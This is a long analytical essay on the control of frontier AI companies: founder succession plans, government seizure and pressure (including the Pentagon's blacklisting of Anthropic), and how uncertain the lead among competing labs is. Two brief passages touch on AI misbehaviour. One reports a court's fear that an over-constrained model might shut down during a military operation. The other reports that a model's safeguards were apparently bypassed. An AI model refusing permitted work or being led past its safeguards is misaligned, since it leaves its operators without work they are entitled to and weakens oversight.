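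The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son eases both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose that a ruler aged 60 will die at 70, that any successor will also rule until 70, and that a coup today has an even chance of success and kills the plotter if it fails. A brother aged 55 can expect 7.5 years in power from a coup and only 5 from waiting. A son aged 35 can expect 17.5 years from a coup and 25 from waiting, so he does better to wait if he is sure to remain the heir. But if he has a 4% chance each year of losing his place, he can expect only about 16.6 years from waiting, which is less than he can expect from a coup.

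### How well succession rules protect rulers

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others a small elite elected the monarch, usually from the royal family, or the crown passed to the ruler's oldest brother.

| Who succeeds | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
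|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elected monarch | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Oldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

After allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell found that a monarch's risk of deposition at any given time was 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. Kings might have adopted primogeniture only where they were already strong, so they also compared periods within the same states and found that the risk was still about two-thirds lower. This rules out permanent differences between states as the explanation, but a king whose power was growing could have both become safer and imposed the new rule.

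Within the same states, monarchs whose brothers were next in line were at least twice as likely to fall as elected monarchs. A ruler seems safer with no clear heir than with an heir of similar age. This is a problem for the head of an AI company, whose most likely successors are colleagues of about the same age who already have access to its systems.

In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, Meng examined successions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and found that very few were hereditary and that having a ruling party did not make a peaceful handover much more likely. In the published version, *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Meng argues that constitutional rules work better, but they have to protect the leader from a coup before the handover and give the successor enough power to take office peacefully. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering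 Coups*, found that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts because they give some ambitious insiders more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes it harder for plotters to find partners.

Naming an heir may protect rulers less than it appears to, though. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, used machine learning to estimate coup risk across 2,400 yearly observations from 103 countries, and found that dictatorships were less likely to have a vice president when that risk was high. If rulers tend to name heirs when they are already secure, countries with named heirs will have fewer coups even if the heirs prevent none. Sharman adds that once a ruler names one person, everyone else knows they have lost. Robert Mugabe fell in Zimbabwe after making it clear that his wife would succeed him, which left her opponents no route to power except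 a coup. Mexican presidents instead kept several ministers guessing until late in their terms, then announced a choice before the losers could organise. That system produced 11 peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000.

Sharman's finding also counts against the natural veil, which predicts that frightened rulers will be the keenest on rules. Most of these rules also settle only who rules next, not what that person may do to anybody else. Kokkonen and Sundell's European data offer some evidence on limits of that kind, because they record which states had parliaments. Monarchs in those states faced about half the risk of deposition, but the difference disappeared in comparisons within states. The evidence that relying on a young son made a king safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing power did.

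### China's limits on its leaders

China after Mao is a good test of whether fear of a future leader produces lasting rules. Deng had twice lost his posts under Mao, and in 1980 he criticised the party for concentrating power in a few people who kept it for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and the party began to retire officials at fixed ages.

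The limits had large gaps from the start. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, and no term limit applied to the two posts that carry the real power, general secretary of the party and chairman of its military commission. Deng never held the top party post, yet he forced out two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989. Leaders also used the retirement ages against each other. In 1997 the party applied an informal cut-off of 70 to its top committee, which removed Jiang Zemin's rival Qiao Shi, who was 72, but Jiang stayed on at 71. Five years later the party lowered the cut-off to 68, just low enough to remove another rival, Li Ruihuan.

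Even so, handovers became more orderly. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the military post until 2004, and Hu Jintao gave up both in 2012. In March 2018 the national legislature removed the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022, when he was 69, and as president in 2023.

*In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie, argues that ageing leaders restrain the next leader through the arrangements they make for the succession, but that this check is "important, yet impermanent". Deng had picked both Jiang Zemin and Hu, and retired leaders kept some influence over the men who followed them. By 2018 Deng had been dead for 21 years, Jiang Zemin was 91, and Hu had given up all his posts, so few people were left who could have defended the limit against Xi.

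The presidential term limit lasted 36 years, and most of the people who wrote it died before it was abolished. It served them fairly well, since no second Mao appeared in their lifetimes. It protected later leaders less well, and ordinary citizens hardly at all. The limit was already in force in 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing on the orders of Deng and other leaders.

### Who inherits control of AI companies

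Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has the most elaborate succession plan of the leading AI companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that divide control of the company and carry no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company formed by seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

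The founders' power can expire. Their share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the founders' share would have about a 10% chance of lapsing within ten years and about a 51% chance within 20. So the founders are likely to keep control through the years when they expect AI to become transformative.

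Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes. A minority faction therefore cannot capture the 50.1% by provoking a deadlock, so it has less reason to start a fight. This protection weakens as founders leave, because two people are a majority of three.

According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), the founders can also name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. The ranking should prevent a scramble when a founder dies, and the secrecy resembles the Mexican presidents' delay. Heirs who don't know they have been named have no reason to hasten the succession, and disappointed colleagues have nobody to attack. But outsiders cannot judge heirs whose names they don't know.

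The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave, though until then the founders and employees can together overrule it. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements shortly before the listing. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, and a Harvard physicist. Trustees with different backgrounds may be harder for one faction to capture than a single heir would be, but a group that picks its own members can drift towards people who think alike.

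The filing justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase that Reuters reported and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprinted. Someone choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance could not use that argument, because they would not know who they were. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began and whom the company still calls a co-founder, has no say over the share.

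Control of the other companies passes on more simply. OpenAI's nonprofit holds a minority stake but appoints the company's whole board (Porcaro 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*), so the nonprofit's board decides who runs OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit provided little outside check. The arrangement might not last. If the structure made it hard to go public at a good price, one observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it.

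Meta and xAI are each controlled by one man. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of the votes, Porcaro reports. Meta has warned investors in its annual reports that when he dies, his shares will go to whomever he has designated. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts his stake in SpaceX at about 42% of the economic rights and more than 80% of the votes. Either man could leave control to a relative or a friend without asking the other shareholders.

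### Loyal heirs or impartial rules

Controllers who care only about themselves have little reason to worry about what happens after their death. A successor could still prosecute them in retirement, but they can reduce that danger by choosing someone grateful or joining the kind of fund for former members described earlier. Controllers who want their aims to outlive them have more reason to favor impartial rules, because they cannot choose every later successor.

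Suppose that a founder scores the company's future at 90 under a like-minded leader and 10 under a hostile one. An independent court with power over how the company uses AI would lower the first score to 80, because it would also restrict a friend, and raise the second to 50. The founder should want the court if the chance of a hostile leader is above 20%. If each leader has a 90% chance of picking a like-minded successor, and a hostile leader never picks one, that chance grows with every handover:

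| Handovers from now | Chance that the leader is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |

A founder who cares only about the next two handovers should rely on choosing an heir, while one who also cares about the third should want the court. But a hostile leader will also try to abolish the court. If that attempt has an even chance of success, the break-even point rises from 20% to 33%, and only a founder who cares about the fourth handover should want the court. AI that preserved a founder's aims after death would make heirs more reliable. If heirs were 98% reliable, the chance of a hostile leader would not pass even 20% until the twelfth handover.

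Few controllers plan that far ahead, and their colleagues may be willing to accept the heirs they choose. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 dictators who were not monarchs and found that insiders accepted the ruler's son as heir where no party had chosen a ruler before. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the next leader mostly came from the party too. Meta, xAI and Anthropic have never replaced a founding chief executive, so none has an established succession process that could compete with the founder's wishes.

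Concern about successors probably leads most controllers to look for heirs who share their views. Anthropic's founders have gone further than Zuckerberg or Musk by giving an independent trust a majority of the board and letting their own share expire. That could protect the company's mission from a bad heir, but it gives outsiders no power of their own. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to do so.

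## Whether governments will take control of private AI companies

Even if the owners of an AI company choose their heirs carefully, the government could take the company. The owners could also lose much of their power over it long before any formal seizure, because a government can decide how a company's AI is used without owning any shares.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes nationalization as the most extreme of several forms of government control. In the mildest form, a government asks companies to report on their most powerful models and let officials test them. Next, it sets conditions, such as which customers may use a model that is good at hacking. It can then draw the companies into secret military work and claim priority over their computing power. According to the article, the United States would seriously consider outright seizure only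 if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

Equity stakes are hard to place on this range. A 5% stake gives a government money but little control, while requiring official approval for every new model gives it a lot of control but no shares. Owners who mainly want to get rich should worry more about a large stake, and those who want to decide how AI is used should worry more about the approval rule.

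### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents broad powers over industry. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two stronger powers. The president can put the government's orders ahead of other customers', which is routine in defence purchasing. The president can also compel a company to accept a contract, or allocate its services on conditions that the president thinks national defence requires. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

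How far these powers reach depends on what the government demands. If it wants the same model without the company's contractual limits, it can argue that it is asking for an existing product on new terms. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's sweeping language slightly favours the government in this case. Retraining the model to remove its built-in restraints looks more like making a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover. The company could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. The Act no longer lets the president requisition property, because Congress let that part lapse.

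*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, explains that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad power to block or regulate transactions, but only if they involve a foreign country or national and the emergency comes largely from abroad. A president might use the Act to require safety tests before an American company sells AI overseas, but it would be a poor basis for seizing a company that Americans own and run. The memo also discusses a 1934 communications law that lets the president shut down or take over certain electronic devices in an emergency. The wording might cover data centres, but nobody knows whether courts would accept that reading.

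The Constitution sets two further limits. The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, including shares. The Constitution also limits the president's power to order a seizure. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. A president who seized an AI company without authority from Congress would therefore have a weak legal case. If a new statute authorized the seizure, the main legal question would be how much compensation the government owed.

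These limits protect owners better against confiscation than against pressure. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court. Defying an order under the Defense Production Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply first and sue afterwards. If the government tells others to stop dealing with a company, it may not owe the owners compensation, because it has not taken their property.

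### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human in control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

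On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security, by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the government and its contractors, or treat Claude as essential, by using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it on those terms.

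Anthropic refused, and the government chose the first option. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views, without first giving it a proper chance to respond. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported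 that the government would probably appeal.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Because Lin had blocked the wider bans, Anthropic could still sell to other agencies, and to defence contractors for their civilian business.

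Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dispute is not yet settled.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, as Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

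For owners, the case shows how quickly a disagreement over contract terms can threaten the whole business. According to Reuters, Anthropic told the court that the label had cost it billions of dollars, although the government had not taken any shares in the company.

### Proposals for public ownership

In June the debate turned to ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few days earlier, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the public should own half of the big AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from the start of July that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American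 sovereign funds, which are government-owned investment funds.

The government also became more involved in model releases that month. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that invites companies to give officials access to new models for 30 days before release, but does not require a licence. The same month, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's new model Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. No law clearly established who should decide, so officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider improvised.

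Calls for full nationalization continued into the autumn. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. The Cairo Review notes that company leaders themselves make the case for exceptional state power over AI when they compare it to nuclear weapons.

Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed, harming competition, innovation and free speech. It prefers to address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Its objection is strong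 against half-ownership, which would give officials a large say in each company. It is weaker against a passive 5% stake in every leading company, though even a government with a small stake may want to protect its investments from new competitors.

Government ownership is no longer unusual in other industries. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the federal government had bought stakes in 40 companies by November. One was the chipmaker Intel, where a 9.9% stake made the government the largest shareholder. Klaassen regards these purchases as bids for control because the companies did not need rescuing and the government has no plan to sell.

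In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all still privately controlled. According to the Cairo Review, the United States has already begun a soft form of nationalization, in which companies stay private while the state gains more say over what they do, but it is not close to formal nationalization. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. At least the first and third have partly happened with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

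### A cheap way to seize a company

In November 2026, Porcaro argued that price might not be the main obstacle to seizing a company worth more than a trillion dollars. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could buy the whole company for $200 million, or take control by seizing 51% of the shares for $102 million. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking before it went public, 51% would have cost about $714 billion.

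But Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just Anthropic's two special shares, which control the company but carry no claim on its profits. The government would have to pay something, because control of Anthropic is valuable, but perhaps far less than the company is worth. Ordinary shareholders might struggle to claim compensation, since they would keep their shares and the company had warned them that its controllers might act against their financial interests. Other companies whose founders hold most of the votes but a minority of the shares are similarly vulnerable.

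Porcaro accepts that this is unlikely soon. A court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure, shareholders would sue, and engineers might leave. The argument also deals only with the price. A president would still need legal authority, because the *Youngstown* ruling applies to seizing two shares as much as to seizing a whole company. But Congress might be more willing to grant that authority if it did not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars.

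The arrangement that protects Anthropic's founders from their own shareholders also makes a government takeover easier, because without it the government would have to win over thousands of shareholders, which would be slower and more public.

### How China controls its AI companies

China's government has much more power over private companies than the American government does, so it has less need to own them. According to the Cairo Review, companies must register their models, officials review their security and data practices, and the state influences who gets computing power and government contracts. Party officials can also simply tell a company what they expect.

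Seizing a leading AI company could be self-defeating for China, because its AI industry depends on talented young engineers, competition between companies and contact with researchers abroad. A state-run laboratory might lose its best people and fall behind even if it had more computing power. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that Beijing will steer its AI companies from outside while leaving them formally independent, with formal seizure likely only if a company becomes both indispensable and impossible to manage, or in an emergency such as a war over Taiwan.

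American owners may not know for months how a dispute with the government will end, because they can still win in court, as Anthropic did in August. Chinese owners can be fairly sure of losing any serious conflict with the party, but may not know what it will want next. An owner in either country has little chance of limiting the government alone, but American owners have more reason to spend money and effort on strengthening the courts.

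### What owners would pay to avoid seizure

Suppose an owner holds 1,000 units, seizure would leave 10, and the value of the holdings to the owner is their base-10 logarithm. That value is 3 without a seizure and 1 after one. Giving the government 5% of the company leaves the owner with 950 units, for a value of about 2.98. The gift reduces the value by about 0.02, while seizure would reduce it by about 2, so the gift is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of seizure by about one percentage point or more.

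A gift can't remove more danger than there is. The table shows how high the chance of seizure must be for a gift to be worthwhile, even if it makes the owner completely safe:

| Share given to the government | Value rises with the logarithm | Value rises with the square root | Value rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 15% | 33% | 51% |

An owner with a 10% chance of losing the company might therefore welcome Altman's reported proposal but would certainly fight Sanders's. Altman's version also appeals to owners because all the leading companies would give up the same share, so none would fall behind the others.

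It is less clear that a stake would make anyone safer. A government that owns 5% of a company has some financial reason not to ruin it, but in February the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and 5% of the shares would not have given it that. If Klaassen is right that the government buys stakes to gain control, a first stake could even make a second more likely.

The example also assumes that seizure leaves the owner nearly ruined. If courts fully enforced the takings clause, the owner would lose control but keep close to 1,000 units of wealth. That compensation would largely protect an owner who cares mainly about money, but it would not help one who cares about how the company uses AI.

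### Other ways to respond

An owner could try to become indispensable to the government. Officials will hesitate to ban a product they rely on, but they are also more likely to force the company to supply it. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will become less willing to accept a company's limits once they can't do without its models. Hegseth threatened both to ban Claude and to compel Anthropic to supply it. He could ban Claude if the military could manage without it, but otherwise might have had to use compulsion.

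Another response is to find political allies. Suppose an owner has a 10% chance of losing the company during any presidential term. An alliance with one party cuts this to 2% while that party governs but raises it to 25% under its opponents. If each party has an even chance of winning the next election, the overall chance is 13.5%, so the alliance makes the owner less safe. It helps only if the owner can change sides quickly or expects the same party to stay in power, and even then it protects only that owner.

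An owner could also race to become too powerful to seize, but faster progress alarms officials sooner. Suppose a company needs four years to reach that point and has a 5% chance of being seized each year, or about 18.5% overall. If racing cuts the time to two years but doubles the yearly chance to 10%, the overall chance is 19%, so the company gains nothing. The owner would also have a reason to hide its AI's dangerous abilities, which would harm everyone and could itself provoke a seizure if officials found out.

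A fourth response is to support laws that protect any company or person from arbitrary punishment, and only this one leads towards impartial rules. Such a law might require a hearing before the government blacklists anyone, and fair payment if it takes control of a business. In return, the legislature could insist that independent inspectors see how AI companies use their own systems.

Suppose the law's inspections reduce an owner's holdings from 1,000 units to 900, but its compensation rule leaves the owner with 500 units instead of 10 after a seizure. If the value of holdings to the owner is logarithmic, the law is worth having when the chance of seizure is above 2.6%. If there is only a 50% chance that the government will obey the law when it seizes the company, the threshold rises to 5.1%. For an owner with a 10% chance of seizure, even this unreliable law is worth about as much as giving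 away 5% of its holdings to reduce that chance to 7%.

A selfish owner would still prefer the protection without the inspections. Outsiders get the inspections only if their representatives demand them while the state can still threaten owners.

The reaction to Anthropic's case is some evidence that people in the industry think this way. Four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling put other American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). But Rozenshtein notes that several competitors had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by February. They may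 have hoped that obedience would be an easier way to protect themselves than a general rule.

### When officials become the owners

If a government seized an AI company, the officials who took control would have to decide whether to accept limits on themselves, and some existing limits might disappear. For example, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was only a term in a contract. A government that owned the company could delete that term, and Americans would have to rely on the law for protection.

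Elected officials should in principle be more willing than company founders to accept impartial rules, because they expect to leave office. The next president will inherit any power the current one gains by seizing an AI company, and may use it against the current president's friends. A president who sees an even chance that the other party will win the next election faces a risk of losing power well above the 14% at which the independent court became worthwhile. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules for military AI, which would bind presidents of both parties and every supplier.

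That reasoning depends on elections staying competitive. If officials could use the seized AI to watch opponents and win votes, cutting their chance of losing from 50% to 10%, they would no longer have a selfish reason to support the court. The best time to pass such limits is therefore before a government takes control of an AI company, or in the same law that authorises the seizure. Under *Youngstown*, a president would probably need that law, so Congress could insist on including the limits.

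## How uncertain the race between companies and states is

An owner who keeps the government out can still lose control of advanced AI to a competitor. A company or state that might be in third place by 2028 would have a strong selfish reason to accept impartial rules, but it would have little such reason if it could predict its rank for years ahead.

### How close the contenders are

No public measure reliably ranks the leading companies, but several clues suggest they are close. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. When two companies make similar discoveries within months, neither is likely to be far ahead in mathematics. But they withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell who was first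 or whose discovery went deeper. The companies added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Commercial positions can change quickly. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with four times its revenue in about 16 months. Revenue is a poor measure of capability, but it pays for the computing power that future models need.

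The gap between countries is harder to estimate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

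A head of state can be more confident of leading the race than any chief executive. Suppose three American companies each have a 30% chance of being ahead in two years and a Chinese company has the other 10%. Each American chief executive will probably lose, but the American president has a 90% chance of governing the country that leads. Company leaders therefore have more reason than the president to want rules that protect whoever falls behind.

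### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

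The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

People who follow the field closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR counted Anthropic's unreleased models. A company can therefore know much more about its own progress than about its rivals', and may not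 notice that one of them is getting far ahead.

### How a lead can grow and shrink at once

AI that speeds up research could turn a small lead into a large one, because the leader gets the help first. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that AI doubles the pace of research once it reaches a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader will have made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap in capability will have doubled. The follower will then work at double speed too, and will need only six months to get to where the leader is. The lead is still six months long, but each month of it now represents twice as much progress, which makes it more useful to anyone seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

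If the leader instead sells its model after two months, and the follower's research then speeds up as much as the leader's, the gap stops growing at eight months of progress at the old speed. The follower, working at double speed, can cover that in four months. The leader's AI is further ahead in what it can do, but the leader would lose its position sooner if its research stalled.

A leader who wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to keep its best model for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much the model might be worth to researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so doubling overall progress might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter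 equally,

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

and tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is therefore four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times today, because the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Under the same formula, a rival could keep up by matching a ninefold gain in labour with nine times as much computing power for experiments. It could also wait for the leader's ideas to spread, which takes less work than discovering them. Because new ideas get harder to find, the leader needs more and more help from AI to hold its new pace, while a follower can still copy the easier ones. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes scenarios of AI's future,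 thinks Chinese progress relies largely on American progress.

Experts disagree about how strong these effects will be. Some expect automated research to bring rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*).

The best way to tell which effect is stronger would be to measure how long rivals take to match the leader's unreleased models. If that time falls while progress speeds up, ideas are spreading quickly, but if it rises, the leader has something that others cannot copy or buy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could detect an acceleration from these figures, but they could tell who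 is gaining only if every leading company published them.

Companies have a reason to withhold evidence about their progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That suggests Anthropic thinks its lead, if it has one, rests partly on knowledge that rivals could use. Outside testing is also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

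### How sure a leader can be

METR would not be surprised if progress were really 1.3 times or 3 times as fast as before. In two years, a company at the lower rate would make as much progress as 2.6 years at the old rate, and one at the higher rate as much as 6 years, a difference of about 41 months. Much of the uncertainty is about causes that could speed up every company equally, which would leave the ranking unchanged. But if even a third of the 41 months came from differences between companies, that third would be more than twice as long as a six-month lead.

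The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the company leading today will still be ahead of a rival in two years, assuming that the gap between them is equally likely to grow or shrink and that its changes follow a bell curve. The "typical change" is the standard deviation, which the actual change would exceed about a third of the time.

| Typical change in the gap over two years | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
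|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 69% | 93% |
| 6 months | 63% | 84% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 53% | 60% |

In the resource-sharing model, a favourite refused an even split when its chance of winning was above 92.5% with value logarithmic in resources, or above 70% with value proportional to their square root. By these thresholds, a company with a two-month lead should accept an even split in every row of the table. A company with a six-month lead and square-root value should refuse if the typical change in the lead is below about 11 months. More rivals would lower the leader's chances. The company ahead in two years could still lose later, unless someone gains a decisive advantage at that moment.

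On these figures, the leaders of AI companies are uncertain enough about their rank for the natural veil to affect them. They may not feel that uncertain, though, because each sees their own company's unreleased models but only the public models of its rivals.

### Limits proposed by the companies

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers usually report its logarithm, the *pretraining loss*.

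On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

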